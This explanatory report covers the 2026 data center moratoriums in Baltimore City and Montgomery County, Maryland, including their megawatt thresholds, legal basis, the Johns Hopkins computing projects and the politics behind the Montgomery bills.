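# Data center moratoriums in Baltimore and Montgomery County, Maryland

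## What is a data center moratorium, and who in Maryland can impose one?

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store, process and transmit data. On May 11, 2026, the Baltimore City Council voted to bar new data centers of 10 megawatts or more for one year. That pause became law and was still in force in late September while the council weighed new rules, as Opilo reported in *What we learned this week about Baltimore’s plans for data centers* (2026). In Montgomery County, in the Washington suburbs, county council member Will Jawando introduced a bill on May 12 to stop building permits for data centers for two years. The county council instead voted 11-0 on July 28 for an 18-month pause, using a bill by another member, Evan Glass.

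Other local governments were taking similar action. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, had counted 54 local data center moratoriums across the country by the end of July, according to S&P Global (2026).

Councils use a moratorium to hold off projects while they write new zoning rules, which takes months of drafting and hearings. A developer who gets a permit in the meantime may be able to build under the old rules, because Maryland courts generally protect a project from a later zoning change once the owner holds a valid permit and has visibly started work. To apply new rules to a particular project, a county therefore has to finish them before that point or withhold the permit until they are finished. WTOP (2026) reported that in June Marilyn Balcombe, the Montgomery council's vice president, described a moratorium as a reason to "work harder" on regulations.

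### What a large data center is

Data centers vary widely in size, and both laws are aimed at the large ones. *ZTA 26-01, Commercial Uses* (Berbert, Govoni and Sharma, 2026), a review by Montgomery County's planning staff, puts the average facility at about 100,000 square feet, the size of a large grocery store. Many are under 20,000 square feet and serve one or a few local businesses. The largest, built for cloud storage and AI, exceed a million square feet, the size of a regional shopping mall. These figures are rough because the planners took them, according to their footnote, from a Google AI search that drew on a regional planning group's report and an IBM article.

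Montgomery County already has at least four data centers, all close to homes. Two occupy part of an ordinary office building. The biggest, on Prosperity Drive in Silver Spring, covers 214,000 square feet on about 10 acres. The planners thought private businesses and research facilities probably housed others, which is one reason they wanted the county's definition of a data center to exclude a company's own on-site computer rooms.

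AI has raised demand for the largest data centers. Training an AI model requires thousands of specialized chips running together, often for weeks, and answering users' requests keeps many more running around the clock. These chips use far more electricity than ordinary server processors, and nearly all of it becomes heat that the operator has to remove with fans, chillers or water. The industry calls its largest sites hyperscale data centers. The term has no single agreed definition, but Montgomery County sets the threshold at 25 megawatts.

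### What 10 megawatts means

A megawatt is one million watts. Watts measure how fast electricity is being used at a given moment, much as a speedometer measures how fast a car is moving. Multiplying megawatts by hours gives the amount of electricity used, in megawatt-hours, just as multiplying speed by time gives distance.

A data center that draws 10 megawatts without a break for a year uses:

10 megawatts × 24 hours × 365 days = 87,600 megawatt-hours.

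The average Maryland household has used roughly 900 to 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month in recent years, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, or about 11 megawatt-hours a year. At that rate, 87,600 megawatt-hours would supply about 8,000 homes for a year. By the same calculation, Montgomery County's threshold of 25 megawatts equals 219,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about 20,000 homes.

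These figures are upper limits for a facility exactly at each threshold, because few data centers draw full power every hour. A 10-megawatt data center that averaged 70 percent of its capacity would use as much electricity as about 5,600 homes.

The Baltimore bill as introduced covered a facility "capable of using 10 megawatts or more of electricity," as quoted by Baltimore Brew (2026). Some accounts of the vote misstated the unit. Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) described a pause on data centers that use "10 megawatts or more of power annually," and the same phrase appears in *Baltimore City Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a statement from Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that backed the measure. "Annually" is an error because megawatts measure the rate of electricity use, not a yearly total. The phrase can't sensibly be read as 10 megawatt-hours a year either, since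 that is slightly less than one average Maryland home uses.

Baltimore's test looks at what a facility is "capable of using," so an operator cannot escape it by promising to run at half capacity. Montgomery's July bill, as quoted by The Banner, covers any building or group of buildings whose "aggregate monthly electricity demand" is 25 megawatts or more, or is expected to reach that level. "Aggregate" means that a developer cannot split a campus into smaller buildings and count each one separately. "Monthly demand" most naturally means the highest rate of use recorded during the month, which is how utilities measure demand when billing large customers. On that reading, the bill does not repeat Baltimore's mistake.

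The gap between the thresholds has a practical effect. A 15-megawatt data center falls under the Baltimore ban and outside the Montgomery one.

### Who decides what

Local governments in Maryland decide what people may build and where. Baltimore is an independent city, and its council writes its zoning code. It is separate from Baltimore County, which surrounds most of the city and has its own council and data center pause. Both the city and Montgomery County have home rule, the authority to pass laws on local matters without going to the state legislature each time.

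A Maryland council has firmer legal ground for a moratorium than a Virginia locality does, though a developer can still take it to court. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, a briefing by the law firm Venable, contrasts Maryland's home rule with Virginia's Dillon's Rule, under which a locality has only the powers the state has given it. In July the supervisors of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted 6-1 to have their staff study a pause on data center applications. Their county attorney told them that Virginia law permits moratoriums only in narrow circumstances, such as when Virginia Beach delayed building permits during a water crisis. Front Royal, Virginia, has adopted a pause anyway.

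The Maryland General Assembly can set rules that bind every locality, including those with home rule. Its members have introduced one bill to make localities above a certain population write a plan for large data centers and adopt zoning to carry it out, and another to bar data centers from certain development districts in Baltimore City. A proposal for a temporary statewide ban stalled in a House of Delegates committee in February, S&P Global reported.

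The state also has the most direct powers over electricity. Its Public Service Commission regulates utilities, including the rates they charge, and certifies new high-voltage transmission lines. Although a county council can refuse a data center building, it cannot set the price of the electricity the building would use. In a January letter printed with the Montgomery County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), the sponsors of the county's data center zoning told colleagues that energy and water use fall outside the zoning ordinance and need action by the legislature and state agencies.

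PJM, a company overseen by federal regulators, operates the power grid and wholesale electricity market for a region that includes Maryland and Virginia. No Maryland council has authority over it. If a developer turned away from Baltimore builds in northern Virginia instead, the facility will still draw on the same regional grid. A local moratorium therefore gives a council firm control over noise, land and generators within its borders, but much less influence over the regional power market.

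Which county official may impose a moratorium can also be disputed. Montgomery County Executive Marc Elrich imposed the county's first pause, a six-month halt, by executive order in June. Atmosphere Data Centers, which has proposed a campus at Dickerson, in the county, filed an appeal arguing that Elrich had exceeded his authority. The Banner reported that the county council's 18-month law may be harder to challenge because it went through public hearings and a full legislative vote. Developers can't file the kind of administrative appeal against a statute that Atmosphere filed against the order, but they can still ask a court to strike the statute down. Council President Natali Fani-González's statement to The Banner that developers "can't appeal it" is therefore too strong.

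### Two ways to stop a building

To halt data centers, a local government can change what its zoning code allows or stop issuing the permits that builders need. Baltimore used its zoning code. Jawando's bill in Montgomery County relied on permits, but the county ended up doing both.

A zoning code divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Baltimore's Bill 26-0158 made a data center "a prohibited use Citywide," according to the March agenda republished on tldrgov's *Baltimore City Council* (2026). The code allows a prohibited use nowhere in the jurisdiction, so an owner cannot move the project to another district or seek an exception at a hearing. The ban applies to the activity itself, so it covers converting an old warehouse into a large data center as well as building a new one. Zoning law usually allows a use that was legal when it began to continue after the rules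 change, and the ban does not cover facilities too small to meet the 10-megawatt definition. The bill also contained a sunset clause, which ends the prohibition automatically on a set date unless the council acts.

Withholding building permits blocks projects at a later stage, because a building permit is the government's permission to start construction and usually the last approval a project needs. Jawando's bill would have barred the county's Department of Permitting Services from issuing building permits for data centers for two years after the law took effect, according to MoCo Monitor's *Two-Year Data Center Building Permit Moratorium Introduced* (2026). The Glass bill that passed in July also halts permits and runs until early 2028, according to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*. It covers projects that had not yet received building permits, S&P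 Global reported. Existing data centers can keep operating.

Both Montgomery bills were expedited, meaning they were written to take effect sooner than ordinary bills. The Banner reported that the pause would begin once Elrich signed it. Mo-Co Alliance's *18 Month Moratorium + Companion Prohibition ZTA Passes at MoCo Council* (2026), a post by a group that campaigns for the county's farmland, says less precisely that an expedited bill takes effect immediately on a council vote.

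A halt on permits alone leaves the zoning code unchanged. Developers can keep buying land, drawing plans and negotiating with the utility, then apply under the same rules when the halt ends. Montgomery County's old rules would have let them seek approval for a data center in any zone as a conditional use, because the code did not list data centers and the county treated them as communications facilities.

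A conditional use is an activity that the zoning code allows only after a case-by-case hearing and under set conditions. In Montgomery County, an examiner in the Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings conducts the hearing. The office notifies the public, takes evidence much as a court would, and issues a binding decision that can include requirements for things such as noise or screening. An applicant who meets the standards has a good claim to approval, so opponents are not guaranteed a refusal.

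In January three council members, Fani-González, Balcombe and Laurie-Anne Sayles, sought to narrow this with a zoning text amendment (ZTA), a change to the wording of the county's zoning code. (MyMCMedia credits the amendment to another member, Andrew Friedson, but the council's own papers list these three.) The council passes ZTAs as the "District Council," its role under the state law that governs zoning in the Washington suburbs. As introduced, ZTA 26-01 would have defined data centers for the first time and allowed them only in industrial zones, as a conditional use. The code shows where each use is allowed in a table of uses and zones, where "C" marks a conditional use and a blank cell means the zone does not allow the use.

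In *Data Center Legislation*, a July 15 memo to their colleagues, sponsors Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026) said the county needed more time to write comprehensive safeguards. They proposed instead to amend ZTA 26-01 to define hyperscale data centers and prohibit them in every zone. The council passed both the amended ZTA and the permit pause 11-0 on July 28.

The two Montgomery measures overlap but may end at different times. The permit pause lasts 18 months. Fani-González and colleagues described the zoning prohibition as a bridge to a later, comprehensive ZTA, so it would end when the council votes to replace it, not on a set date. If the council hasn't agreed on permanent rules after 18 months, the permitting department could issue permits again, but under the sponsors' plan the zoning code would still prohibit data centers of 25 megawatts or more.

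## What did Baltimore's City Council pass on May 11, 2026?

The council passed Council Bill 26-0158, which combines the one-year ban on data centers of 10 megawatts or more with a nine-month study of their effects. Mayor Brandon Scott appears to have signed it within two days. No project of that size is known to have been awaiting approval, so the law has mainly kept out new proposals while the city decides on its rules.

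### From introduction to signature

Council President Zeke Cohen introduced the bill on March 23 for two main reasons. Utility bills from Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) had risen sharply, and he wanted to keep data centers from adding to them. He also argued that data centers and the equipment that serves them often end up in majority-Black neighborhoods, which in Baltimore already have worse air and more asthma, according to Pryce, in *Baltimore considers data center freeze as residents face surging BGE bills*.

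Eleven of the council's 15 members cosponsored the bill, The Banner reported, three more than a majority. The main criticism in March came from people who wanted the city to go further. The Community Law Center, a nonprofit that represents neighborhood groups, had been drafting zoning restrictions with Councilwoman Odette Ramos since December. The center supported Cohen's pause but saw no value in "'studying' data center zoning for another year," one of its attorneys wrote in an email quoted in *Trying to get in front of an issue that’s dogged him* (Shen, 2026). Cohen declined to take a position on the center's draft and said he wanted to start with the pause. His approach was faster because the council could agree to a one-year prohibition without first settling how far data centers should be from homes or how much noise they may make.

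Councilmembers Phylicia Porter and Zac Blanchard sponsored a separate resolution for an informational hearing, which the Public Health and Environment Committee held on May 6. The committee required the city's Planning, Law, Finance, Health and Public Works departments to appear, according to the agenda republished in tldrgov's *Public Health & Environment Committee* (2026). It could only invite the state's Public Service Commission and Office of People's Counsel, which represents residential utility customers, because the council has no power over state agencies. The committee wanted to know how a data center might affect the city, which zoning and development standards work best, and what technology can limit harm to health and the environment. According to Govly's brief summary, *City Council Hearing* (2026), speakers also made a case for data centers, citing jobs, tax revenue and the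 projects in Frederick County, Maryland.

The next day the Land Use and Transportation Committee amended the moratorium bill and sent it to the full council. Most of the public testimony favored a pause. Brittany Baker, Maryland director of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, argued that developers allowed to build during the pause would gain "unwarranted political power to influence the regulatory process." Her group endorsed the amended bill.

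The full council passed that version on Monday, May 11. Neither Baltimore Fishbowl nor the advocacy groups that welcomed the result gave a vote count. A Baltimore bill goes through three readings: its introduction, a second reading after a committee has reported on it, and a third for final passage. Because the committee acted on a Thursday and the council passed the bill the following Monday, the last two readings almost certainly took place on the same night. Govly's *City Council Meeting* (2026) mentions several bills that went through same-day third readings on May 11, though it does not name them. According to a note on the council's March agenda, republished by tldrgov, same-day advancement requires 12 votes, which suggests the bill had at least that much support.

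If the council followed that rule, at least 12 of the 15 members voted to move the bill forward. A member could support that step and still oppose the bill, but a close final vote is unlikely because the bill has 11 cosponsors.

The signing date is also uncertain. The day after the vote, *Data Center Moratorium Bill Passes Baltimore City Council*, a statement from the Chesapeake network's political arm, CCAN Action Fund, described the bill as on its way to Scott. On May 13, the NAACP (2026) credited its own research with guiding Scott's decision to "sign off on the bold move." The same release wrongly dates the council's vote to May 13, perhaps because Scott signed the bill that day and the writer confused the two events, but it doesn't give a signing date. In any case, Opilo described the moratorium as in force on September 25.

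### What the law prohibits

The bill as introduced defines a data center as a facility, or a portion of one, that is used for "remote storage, processing, and distribution of data" and can use 10 megawatts or more. A steel plant that draws 15 megawatts doesn't count because it isn't used for data. Most people would call a building full of servers a data center, but under the bill it isn't one if it can draw only 3 megawatts, as the Miami Herald's *Johns Hopkins advances $192M data center as Baltimore debates moratorium*, a reprinted Baltimore Sun story, pointed out.

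The words "a portion of a facility" prevent an owner from avoiding the ban by putting a large data center on several floors of an office tower. They are less useful for a campus, because the definition in Cohen's original bill doesn't say to add up the demand of a group of buildings, as Montgomery County's law does. A developer could propose two 9-megawatt buildings on adjoining lots and argue that each is a separate facility. City officials could answer that buildings with one owner and one substation are a single facility, and a court might have to decide.

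Baltimore did not ban data centers before the moratorium, according to CBS News' *Baltimore moves closer to pausing data center construction in the city*. If the moratorium ends before the council adopts permanent rules, the earlier zoning rules will return and developers will be able to apply under them.

WMAR's *Baltimore City Council committee advances bill to pause new data center development* lists several changes the committee made on May 7: a required study, community input and a one-year sunset. The sunset probably revised an existing clause, because the official title of the March bill already provided for "the termination of certain provisions." The study requirement was a more substantial change. Cohen had always described the year as a time for study, but the title of his original bill did not mention a study, and the amendment required one.

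The committee also delayed the start of the ban by 30 days so that officials could plan how to enforce it, according to Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026) for May 7. That source reads like an automated summary, so it needs some caution. But the delay would match Baltimore's usual practice. City ordinances normally take effect 30 days after enactment unless they set a special date, as the original bill did, so the committee may have just restored the usual delay.

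A developer starting from nothing in mid-May could hardly have used those 30 days to get ahead of the ban, because it would have had to obtain a permit and visibly start work by mid-June.

### When the study is due and the ban ends

The Department of Planning has nine months to carry out the study, according to CCAN Action Fund. It must examine how new data centers would affect the city's energy infrastructure, ratepayers and economy, as well as the environment and public health, and it must involve residents.

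The deadlines depend on when Scott signed the bill and on whether the law counts from his signature or from the day it took effect. If he signed on May 13 and the 30-day delay applied, the law took effect on June 12, which gives these dates:

| If the clock started on | Study due | Ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2026 (signature) | about February 13, 2027 | about May 13, 2027 |
| June 12, 2026 (effective date) | about March 12, 2027 | about June 12, 2027 |

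The later dates are more likely if the one-year sunset is meant to give the city a full year of protection. In March, before the committee added the delay, WCBM's *Baltimore City Council introduces one-year moratorium on data centers* described the ban as lasting one year "following enactment," which would suggest the earlier dates.

On either schedule, the council will have about three months between receiving the study and the end of the moratorium. The moratorium bill took seven weeks from introduction to passage, so three months is workable, but permanent zoning rules involve many more decisions. The council can also extend the moratorium with another ordinance.

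Council members have proposed rules without waiting for the study. WMAR's *Debate over data centers returns to Baltimore City* reports that the Planning Commission held a hearing in late August on Porter's Bill 26-0174, which would require the council to approve data centers case by case. Starting early makes a gap in the rules less likely, but the council could settle the main questions before the Planning Department has reported on them. A separate state study, due in September 2026, was meant to give the city some evidence sooner.

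Supporters of the moratorium disagree about what the year is for. Cohen told the committee that the city would use it "to study impacts and develop conditional use standards," The Banner reported. The city would need such standards only if it eventually allowed some large data centers. In a statement quoted by Baltimore Fishbowl, Jomar Lloyd, an organizer with Food & Water Watch, called the year a chance to decide "if — not how" data centers can coexist with Baltimore's needs. The study topics listed in published accounts are consistent with either purpose.

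### The dispute over 10 and 25 megawatts

The Baltimore Development Corporation, the city's economic development agency, asked the committee to raise the threshold from 10 to 25 megawatts. Its representative, Tom Whelley, said the agency supported the policy but feared the bill might apply to a large power user "that is not a data center," according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium*. He also wanted the city to match the state's 25-megawatt level. The committee accepted other suggestions from the agency but kept the threshold at 10 megawatts.

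Cohen answered that the committee's second amendment had already solved the problem. He said the law prohibits only facilities that are data centers. WCBM quoted his explanation but not the amendment's wording, and the explanation helps only if that wording makes clear what counts as a data center.

Even without the amendment, the moratorium would not have covered most large power users. A factory that uses a lot of electricity is not a data center, because the definition also requires the remote handling of data. Institutions that do both are harder to classify. A hospital might store records for clinics across the region but use most of its electricity for lighting, ventilation and medical equipment. If its whole campus could draw 10 megawatts, an official might read "a portion of a facility" to mean that the server room was a prohibited data center, even though the servers used only a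 small part of that power.

A 25-megawatt threshold would have been a poor remedy for this because it would have protected a 15-megawatt hospital but not a 30-megawatt one, and it would have allowed genuine data centers between 10 and 25 megawatts. It would be more direct to exempt hospitals by name or to count only the electricity that the data center portion can use. According to Govly's summary, the committee discussed excluding hospitals and research institutions, but the summary does not list that exclusion as an approved amendment.

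Whelley's argument for matching the state is stronger, since a single threshold is simpler for companies and officials. But Baltimore had a reason to choose a lower number, because a city zoning rule serves a different purpose from a state rule on large electricity customers. Although a 15-megawatt data center makes little difference to a regional grid, its cooling equipment and backup generators could greatly affect people living on the next block.

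### The Johns Hopkins projects

Long before Cohen introduced his bill, some residents of north Baltimore worried that Johns Hopkins University would build a data center near their homes. The university is building its Data Science and AI Institute on nearly 10 acres at the southwest side of its Homewood campus. It plans two four-story buildings with 500,000 square feet of offices, labs and classrooms. About 1,800 people signed a petition against the project, and the removal of city street trees set off months of protests. Some neighbors also feared that the university would later fill the buildings with servers.

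Hopkins has repeatedly denied this. In December 2025 the university needed permission from the Board of Estimates, the five-member panel that approves city contracts and spending, to remove trees and do stormwater work. Cohen, who chaired the meeting, asked Hopkins representatives to repeat their promise never to turn the institute into a data center. They did, and the board approved the work. In March, Hillary Gonzalez of the group Sacred Parks and Waterways told Shen that she was still waiting for Cohen to get the promise in writing. Her request was reasonable, because a spoken promise is hard to enforce years later.

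Another dispute followed in April over a new underground power line. Hopkins asked to run a $3.7 million conduit 12 blocks from a BGE substation to the institute site at its own expense. The board's agenda said the conduit would serve the institute's new buildings, but Lee Coyle, the university's senior director of planning and architecture, told the board it would serve the whole campus, which needed more electricity to replace fossil fuels. "The confusion here is pretty palpable," Ramos said, according to Baltimore Brew's *BOE approves new electrical line under city streets to Hopkins’ Homewood campus* (2026). The board approved the line moments later without asking Hopkins to explain the difference.

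Neither description proves that Hopkins is planning a data center. The line will operate at 13,200 volts, but the power it can deliver also depends on the current and the number of circuits. One ordinary three-phase circuit at that voltage, carrying 400 amps, delivers about 9 megawatts. That could help electrify the heating of a large campus or supply a fair-sized data center.

The university says the institute will need no more electricity than a typical academic building. A plausible rate for a building with labs is 20 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year. At that rate, 500,000 square feet would use 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.1 megawatts. Even two or three times that much would be far below Baltimore's threshold, so the moratorium will not affect the institute if Hopkins keeps its word.

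But Hopkins is building a data center elsewhere in the city. On May 6, the day before the committee vote, the state's Board of Public Works approved $9.04 million for a 25,000-square-foot computing center at the university's Bayview campus in East Baltimore. The project will cost $192 million, the Miami Herald reported, so the state grant covers less than 5 percent. The center will support research in medicine, physics, engineering and other fields, and will also serve the new institute at Homewood. This makes the university's denial more believable, since the institute's heavy computing can be done at Bayview, but it also shows that the institute depends on a data center.

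Hopkins spokesperson Doug Donovan told The Banner that the Bayview center would be under 10 megawatts but could not provide an exact figure. Despite its modest floor area, the building could hold enough of the newest AI servers to reach 10 megawatts, since a single rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts and fewer than 100 racks would be needed. A university serving researchers in many fields would probably install a mix of machines that uses less power, but the city would still need the actual design capacity to confirm that the project falls outside the ban.

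The university already has a computing center at Bayview, which opened in 2015. Its designers planned for 2 megawatts at first, with connections for up to 7 megawatts of computing equipment, according to the architecture firm CallisonRTKL's project description, *Maryland Advanced Research Computing Center*. Cooling would require additional power. If the city counted the old and new centers as one facility, their combined capacity might exceed 10 megawatts even though neither does alone. Unless the city exempts research institutions, whether the moratorium applies to the new center depends on its wattage and on how the city defines a facility.

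*MD Data Centers* (2026), from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and less government spending, described the Baltimore ban as "notably excluding" the Hopkins project. That is correct if Donovan's description is accurate. It doesn't show that the council chose the 10-megawatt threshold to help the university, and the threshold also exempts a private company's data center of the same size. But the law gave little to residents who wanted the city to control Hopkins' computing plans. The Community Law Center's draft would have given them more, because its definition of a data center had no 10-megawatt minimum.

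### What the moratorium stopped

None of the news coverage of the bill mentions a pending application for a data center of 10 megawatts or more. The most likely location was Baltimore Peninsula, the waterfront redevelopment in South Baltimore formerly called Port Covington. CBS News reported that council members believed a data center would go there, and BGE had been planning a transmission line for the area.

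BGE had already halted the transmission project in March, according to Pryce. The Utility RELIEF Act, which the General Assembly passed in April, then blocked the data center, The Banner reported. Blanchard had also introduced a city bill to keep data centers out of tax increment financing districts, where a city borrows for roads and other public works and repays the debt from the growth in property taxes.

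The moratorium therefore added a second barrier at Baltimore Peninsula and the first one in the rest of the city. It is unknown how many companies would otherwise have tried to build, though The Banner reported growing interest in data centers in and around the city. The city also lowered its legal risk by acting before anyone applied, since no developer is known to have lost a permit to the ban.

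## What did Will Jawando's two-year bill propose, and what became of it?

Jawando's Expedited Bill 24-26 would have stopped Montgomery County from issuing building permits for data centers for two years. The council never enacted it. On July 28 it instead passed Expedited Bill 19-26, sponsored by Jawando's election rival Evan Glass, after extending that bill's moratorium from six months to 18. The council also amended the zoning code to prohibit data centers of 25 megawatts or more until it agrees on permanent rules. Jawando, who was elected county executive in November, voted for both measures.

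### What the bill would have frozen

Jawando, an at-large council member, introduced Bill 24-26 on May 12, and Kristin Mink, who represents District 5, cosponsored it. The two-year moratorium would have started when the bill took effect. If the council had passed it in late July, when it voted on Glass's bill, no developer could have obtained a permit before the summer of 2028.

The county's Planning Board could have kept reviewing site plans during the freeze, so a developer might have needed only a permit by the end of the two years. A large project that still had months of planning review ahead would have been delayed by less than two years.

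Neither the council's summary of the bill, as relayed by MoCo Monitor, nor FOX 5 D.C.'s *Montgomery County considers 2-year data center moratorium bill* gives a minimum size for a data center. Jawando and Mink said the bill would apply to all data center projects, according to The MoCo Show, a local news site. If the text had no threshold, the bill would have covered small facilities that serve a few local businesses as well as the largest campuses. The county code did not define a data center, a gap that council member Dawn Luedtke later called "a big problem."

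### Jawando's reasons and conditions

Jawando announced the plan at a CCAN Action Fund rally on March 13, two months before he introduced the bill. He cited electricity costs, clean water, air quality and grid capacity. His main argument, which he repeated in May, was that the county could recover from a delay but not from a bad decision. "In two years, there will still be demand to build data centers," he told the rally, as The Banner reported. "But what we can't get back is clean water once it's gone."

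This argument is strongest for local effects such as noise and water use, which the county can prevent by refusing a permit. It is weaker for electricity prices, because a project that moved to Virginia would still use the regional grid. It also depends on developers waiting or others replacing them, which the industry disputes.

When the bill was introduced, Jawando also complained that a data center would pay the same tax rate as a single-family home. That is true of the land and the building, because Maryland law generally requires a county to tax all real property at one rate. Servers and other business equipment fall under a separate personal property tax, which a county may set at up to two and a half times the real property rate. Without a tax break, a data center would therefore pay a higher overall rate than a house. A special rate for data center buildings would probably require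 a change in state law, so a pause could give the county time to request that change but not the power to set the rate.

Jawando's figures for data centers' share of Virginia's electricity were imprecise. In May, FOX 5 quoted him as saying that half of the state's power was "coming from data centers"; he must have meant going to them. His campaign page, *We Won a Moratorium on Data Centers*, later put the share at 40 percent. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, estimated about a quarter for 2023. Half was an exaggeration, though the share has grown since 2023 and is the highest of any state by any of these figures.

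Jawando did not want to ban data centers permanently. "This isn't about, No AI, no never," he told FOX 5. His conditions for later projects were that they run entirely on clean energy, use union labor and receive no tax incentives, according to MoCo Monitor's *Jawando Calls for Two-Year Data Center Moratorium in County* (2026).

None of the summaries lists these conditions as part of Bill 24-26, which would only have provided time to adopt them. The county has more power to impose some of them than others. It can refuse to grant its own tax breaks, but it can't repeal the state's. Federal labor law makes it much easier for a local government to require union labor on construction it pays for than on a private company's project. The clean energy condition had the best prospects in the council, because Council President Natali Fani-González, Vice President Marilyn Balcombe and Laurie-Anne Sayles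 had already proposed something similar. In April they offered amendments to their zoning measure, ZTA 26-01, that would require developers to show how they would buy or produce 100 percent clean energy, The Banner reported.

### How Glass's bill compared

Glass, another at-large member, had introduced Bill 19-26 on May 5, a week before Jawando's bill. Glass's earlier Bill 4-26 would have created a task force on data centers, but two committees voted it down 3-2 on March 9, according to MoCo Monitor's *County Committees Vote Against Data Center Task Force Bill* (2026). Some critics thought the task force unnecessary, and others feared it would delay more substantial action such as zoning.

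The Banner found "no major difference" between the two bills apart from the length of the moratorium. Both were expedited bills that dealt with permits and would have expired automatically. Neither had a cosponsor in the days before Jawando introduced his.

The official descriptions suggest a smaller difference in how the bills would have worked. Glass's Bill 19-26 would "suspend permit approval processing," according to the council agenda reprinted in The MoCo Show's *Montgomery County to Consider Data Center Moratorium*, while Jawando's Bill 24-26 would have stopped the Department of Permitting Services from issuing permits. Under Jawando's bill, staff could have reviewed an application during the pause and had it ready to approve the day the pause ended. Under Glass's, the review would have started only after the pause, so his six-month pause could have delayed a project by somewhat more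 than six months.

Jawando's bill may also have covered grading permits, which allow a developer to clear and level land before construction. Its official summary mentions only building permits, but Esther Wells, a Republican candidate for county executive who opposed both bills, described them together as a moratorium on "building and grading permits."

Glass's bill was meant to give the county time to "study, evaluate and adopt" laws, zoning requirements or regulations for data centers. Six months was probably too short for that. The council introduced ZTA 26-01, a set of rules already in draft, on January 20 and scheduled a hearing for February 24, but it still had not finished by mid-July. Studying water, power and taxes before writing the rules would have taken longer, which supports Jawando's choice of two years or something close to it.

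### The dispute over Dickerson

The campaigns disagreed about whether Glass's bill would have stopped the largest project in the county, the 360-megawatt campus that Atmosphere Data Centers plans at Dickerson. Jawando's notice for a June 16 press conference presented his bill as the only moratorium proposal that would cover the campus, according to MoCo Monitor's *Council Hearing Set on Two-Year Data Center Permit Moratorium* (2026). Glass had said from the start that Dickerson was a main reason for his bill. *‘The urgency is real’*, a press report reposted on Glass's campaign website, says the bill would pause projects "including a project in Dickerson that already is pending final approval."

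Neither candidate was a neutral source a week before the primary. The Banner compared the two proposals and noticed no major difference except length. The council's summary of Bill 19-26 lists no exemption, but it is short and could easily have left one out.

The disagreement may have come from the word "new." The Banner reported in May that Glass's bill would apply "only to new data center permits" and "could impact" Dickerson. Atmosphere did not yet have a building permit, so any permit it received could count as new. But the word could also have excluded projects already under county review, allowing them to go ahead. Glass clearly intended to stop Dickerson, but it is unconfirmed whether his original wording would have done so. The final version resolved this by covering any project that had not yet received its building permit.

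### Elrich acts first

County Executive Marc Elrich announced an order on Friday, June 12, before the council had chosen between the bills, that stopped the permitting department from accepting or processing applications for new data centers, WTOP News reported. The pause was to last six months, until about December 12. Elrich had informally suggested the same length in February, when he was considering asking the council to act.

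Executive Order 109-26, issued by the Montgomery County Executive (2026), defined a data center as a building or group of buildings, so it could treat a campus as one project. It took effect immediately and applied to projects already proposed, including Dickerson, according to FOX 5 D.C.'s *Montgomery County pausing data center permits for 6 months*. Because the department would not accept applications, the order stopped projects earlier in the process than either bill would have. The Planning Board could keep working with Atmosphere.

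Jawando and Mink spoke at the announcement. Glass attended, but the organizers did not invite him to speak. Elrich later said in a statement on the election that he had endorsed Jawando early in the race. After the announcement, Glass pointed out to WTOP that none of the speakers had supported his task force or six-month pause, but added, "I'm glad that they do now."

His complaint was fair, since Elrich had just imposed a pause of the length Glass had proposed. But the order also left little for Glass's bill to add, because a second six-month pause starting a few weeks after the first would have ended only a few weeks later. The council could still improve on the order by passing a longer pause or giving the pause a firmer legal basis, and Atmosphere's appeal in July made the firmer legal basis more urgent.

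### The hearing and the primary

The council held its public hearing on both bills on June 16. Gannon (2026), speaking for the Montgomery County Civic Federation, an umbrella group for civic associations, urged the council to pass Jawando's bill, arguing that residents kept having to evaluate major proposals "only after those proposals are already well advanced." She also said that some of the issues belonged to state or federal regulators and that this would take time to sort out. GCAAR's *Testimony of the Greater Capital Area Association of REALTORS®* (2026) opposed both bills, as did Wells (2026), who called a multi-year pause "a waste of time."

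Mo-Co Alliance (2026), the farmland group, asked supporters of the two bills to write a single bill in committee, with "clear deliverables" and a provision ending the pause early if the county finished its work. A list of required tasks would have answered a common objection to moratoriums, that officials can let the time pass without writing any rules. The council later settled on a single bill, but news accounts of the final law mention neither a list of tasks nor a way to end the pause early.

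Others at the hearing saw the whole effort as electioneering. Glass's bill had "primary day, June 23rd, written all over it," according to the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers' *Written Testimony Expedited Bill 19-26* (2026). The election explains why there were two bills better than it explains why the council wanted a pause. Glass and Jawando introduced nearly identical bills a week apart, seven weeks before they faced each other in the Democratic primary, and The Banner noted that council members with similar goals often work together on one bill. But Glass had proposed his task force months earlier, and the council passed the pause five weeks after he lost the primary.

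Jawando won the primary by 8,224 votes. Maryland State Archives' *Montgomery County, Maryland* gives the official returns:

| Democratic candidate for county executive | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Will Jawando | 52,744 | 40.1% |
| Andrew Friedson | 44,520 | 33.9% |
| Evan Glass | 29,006 | 22.1% |
| Two others | 5,102 | 3.9% |

The two sponsors of a moratorium together received 62 percent of the vote. Friedson, who was also on the council, had said that data centers should "pay their own way" but had not introduced a bill. The candidates differed on much else, so the result cannot be read as a vote on data centers. But it made Jawando, who wanted the longest pause, the likely next executive. After the primary, he listed a two-year moratorium among his plans for his first day in office, according to *Jawando Declares Victory in Executive Race in Maryland's Largest County*, a summary on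 his website of a Maryland Daily Record article.

### The July compromise

The council's leaders changed their minds between June and July. On June 12, Fani-González welcomed Elrich's order as a chance to finish ZTA 26-01, which would have allowed data centers in industrial zones under certain conditions. In their July 15 memo, Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles instead proposed the temporary prohibition and sent both moratorium bills to the Economic Development Committee.

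Fani-González and two colleagues attributed the change to "extensive discussion and public input." Mo-Co Alliance credited its supporters' calls, emails and testimony. Either explanation could be true, and Jawando's victory three weeks earlier may also have contributed, though the memo doesn't mention it. The three also wanted "some measure of regulatory certainty," which a six-month order under appeal could not provide.

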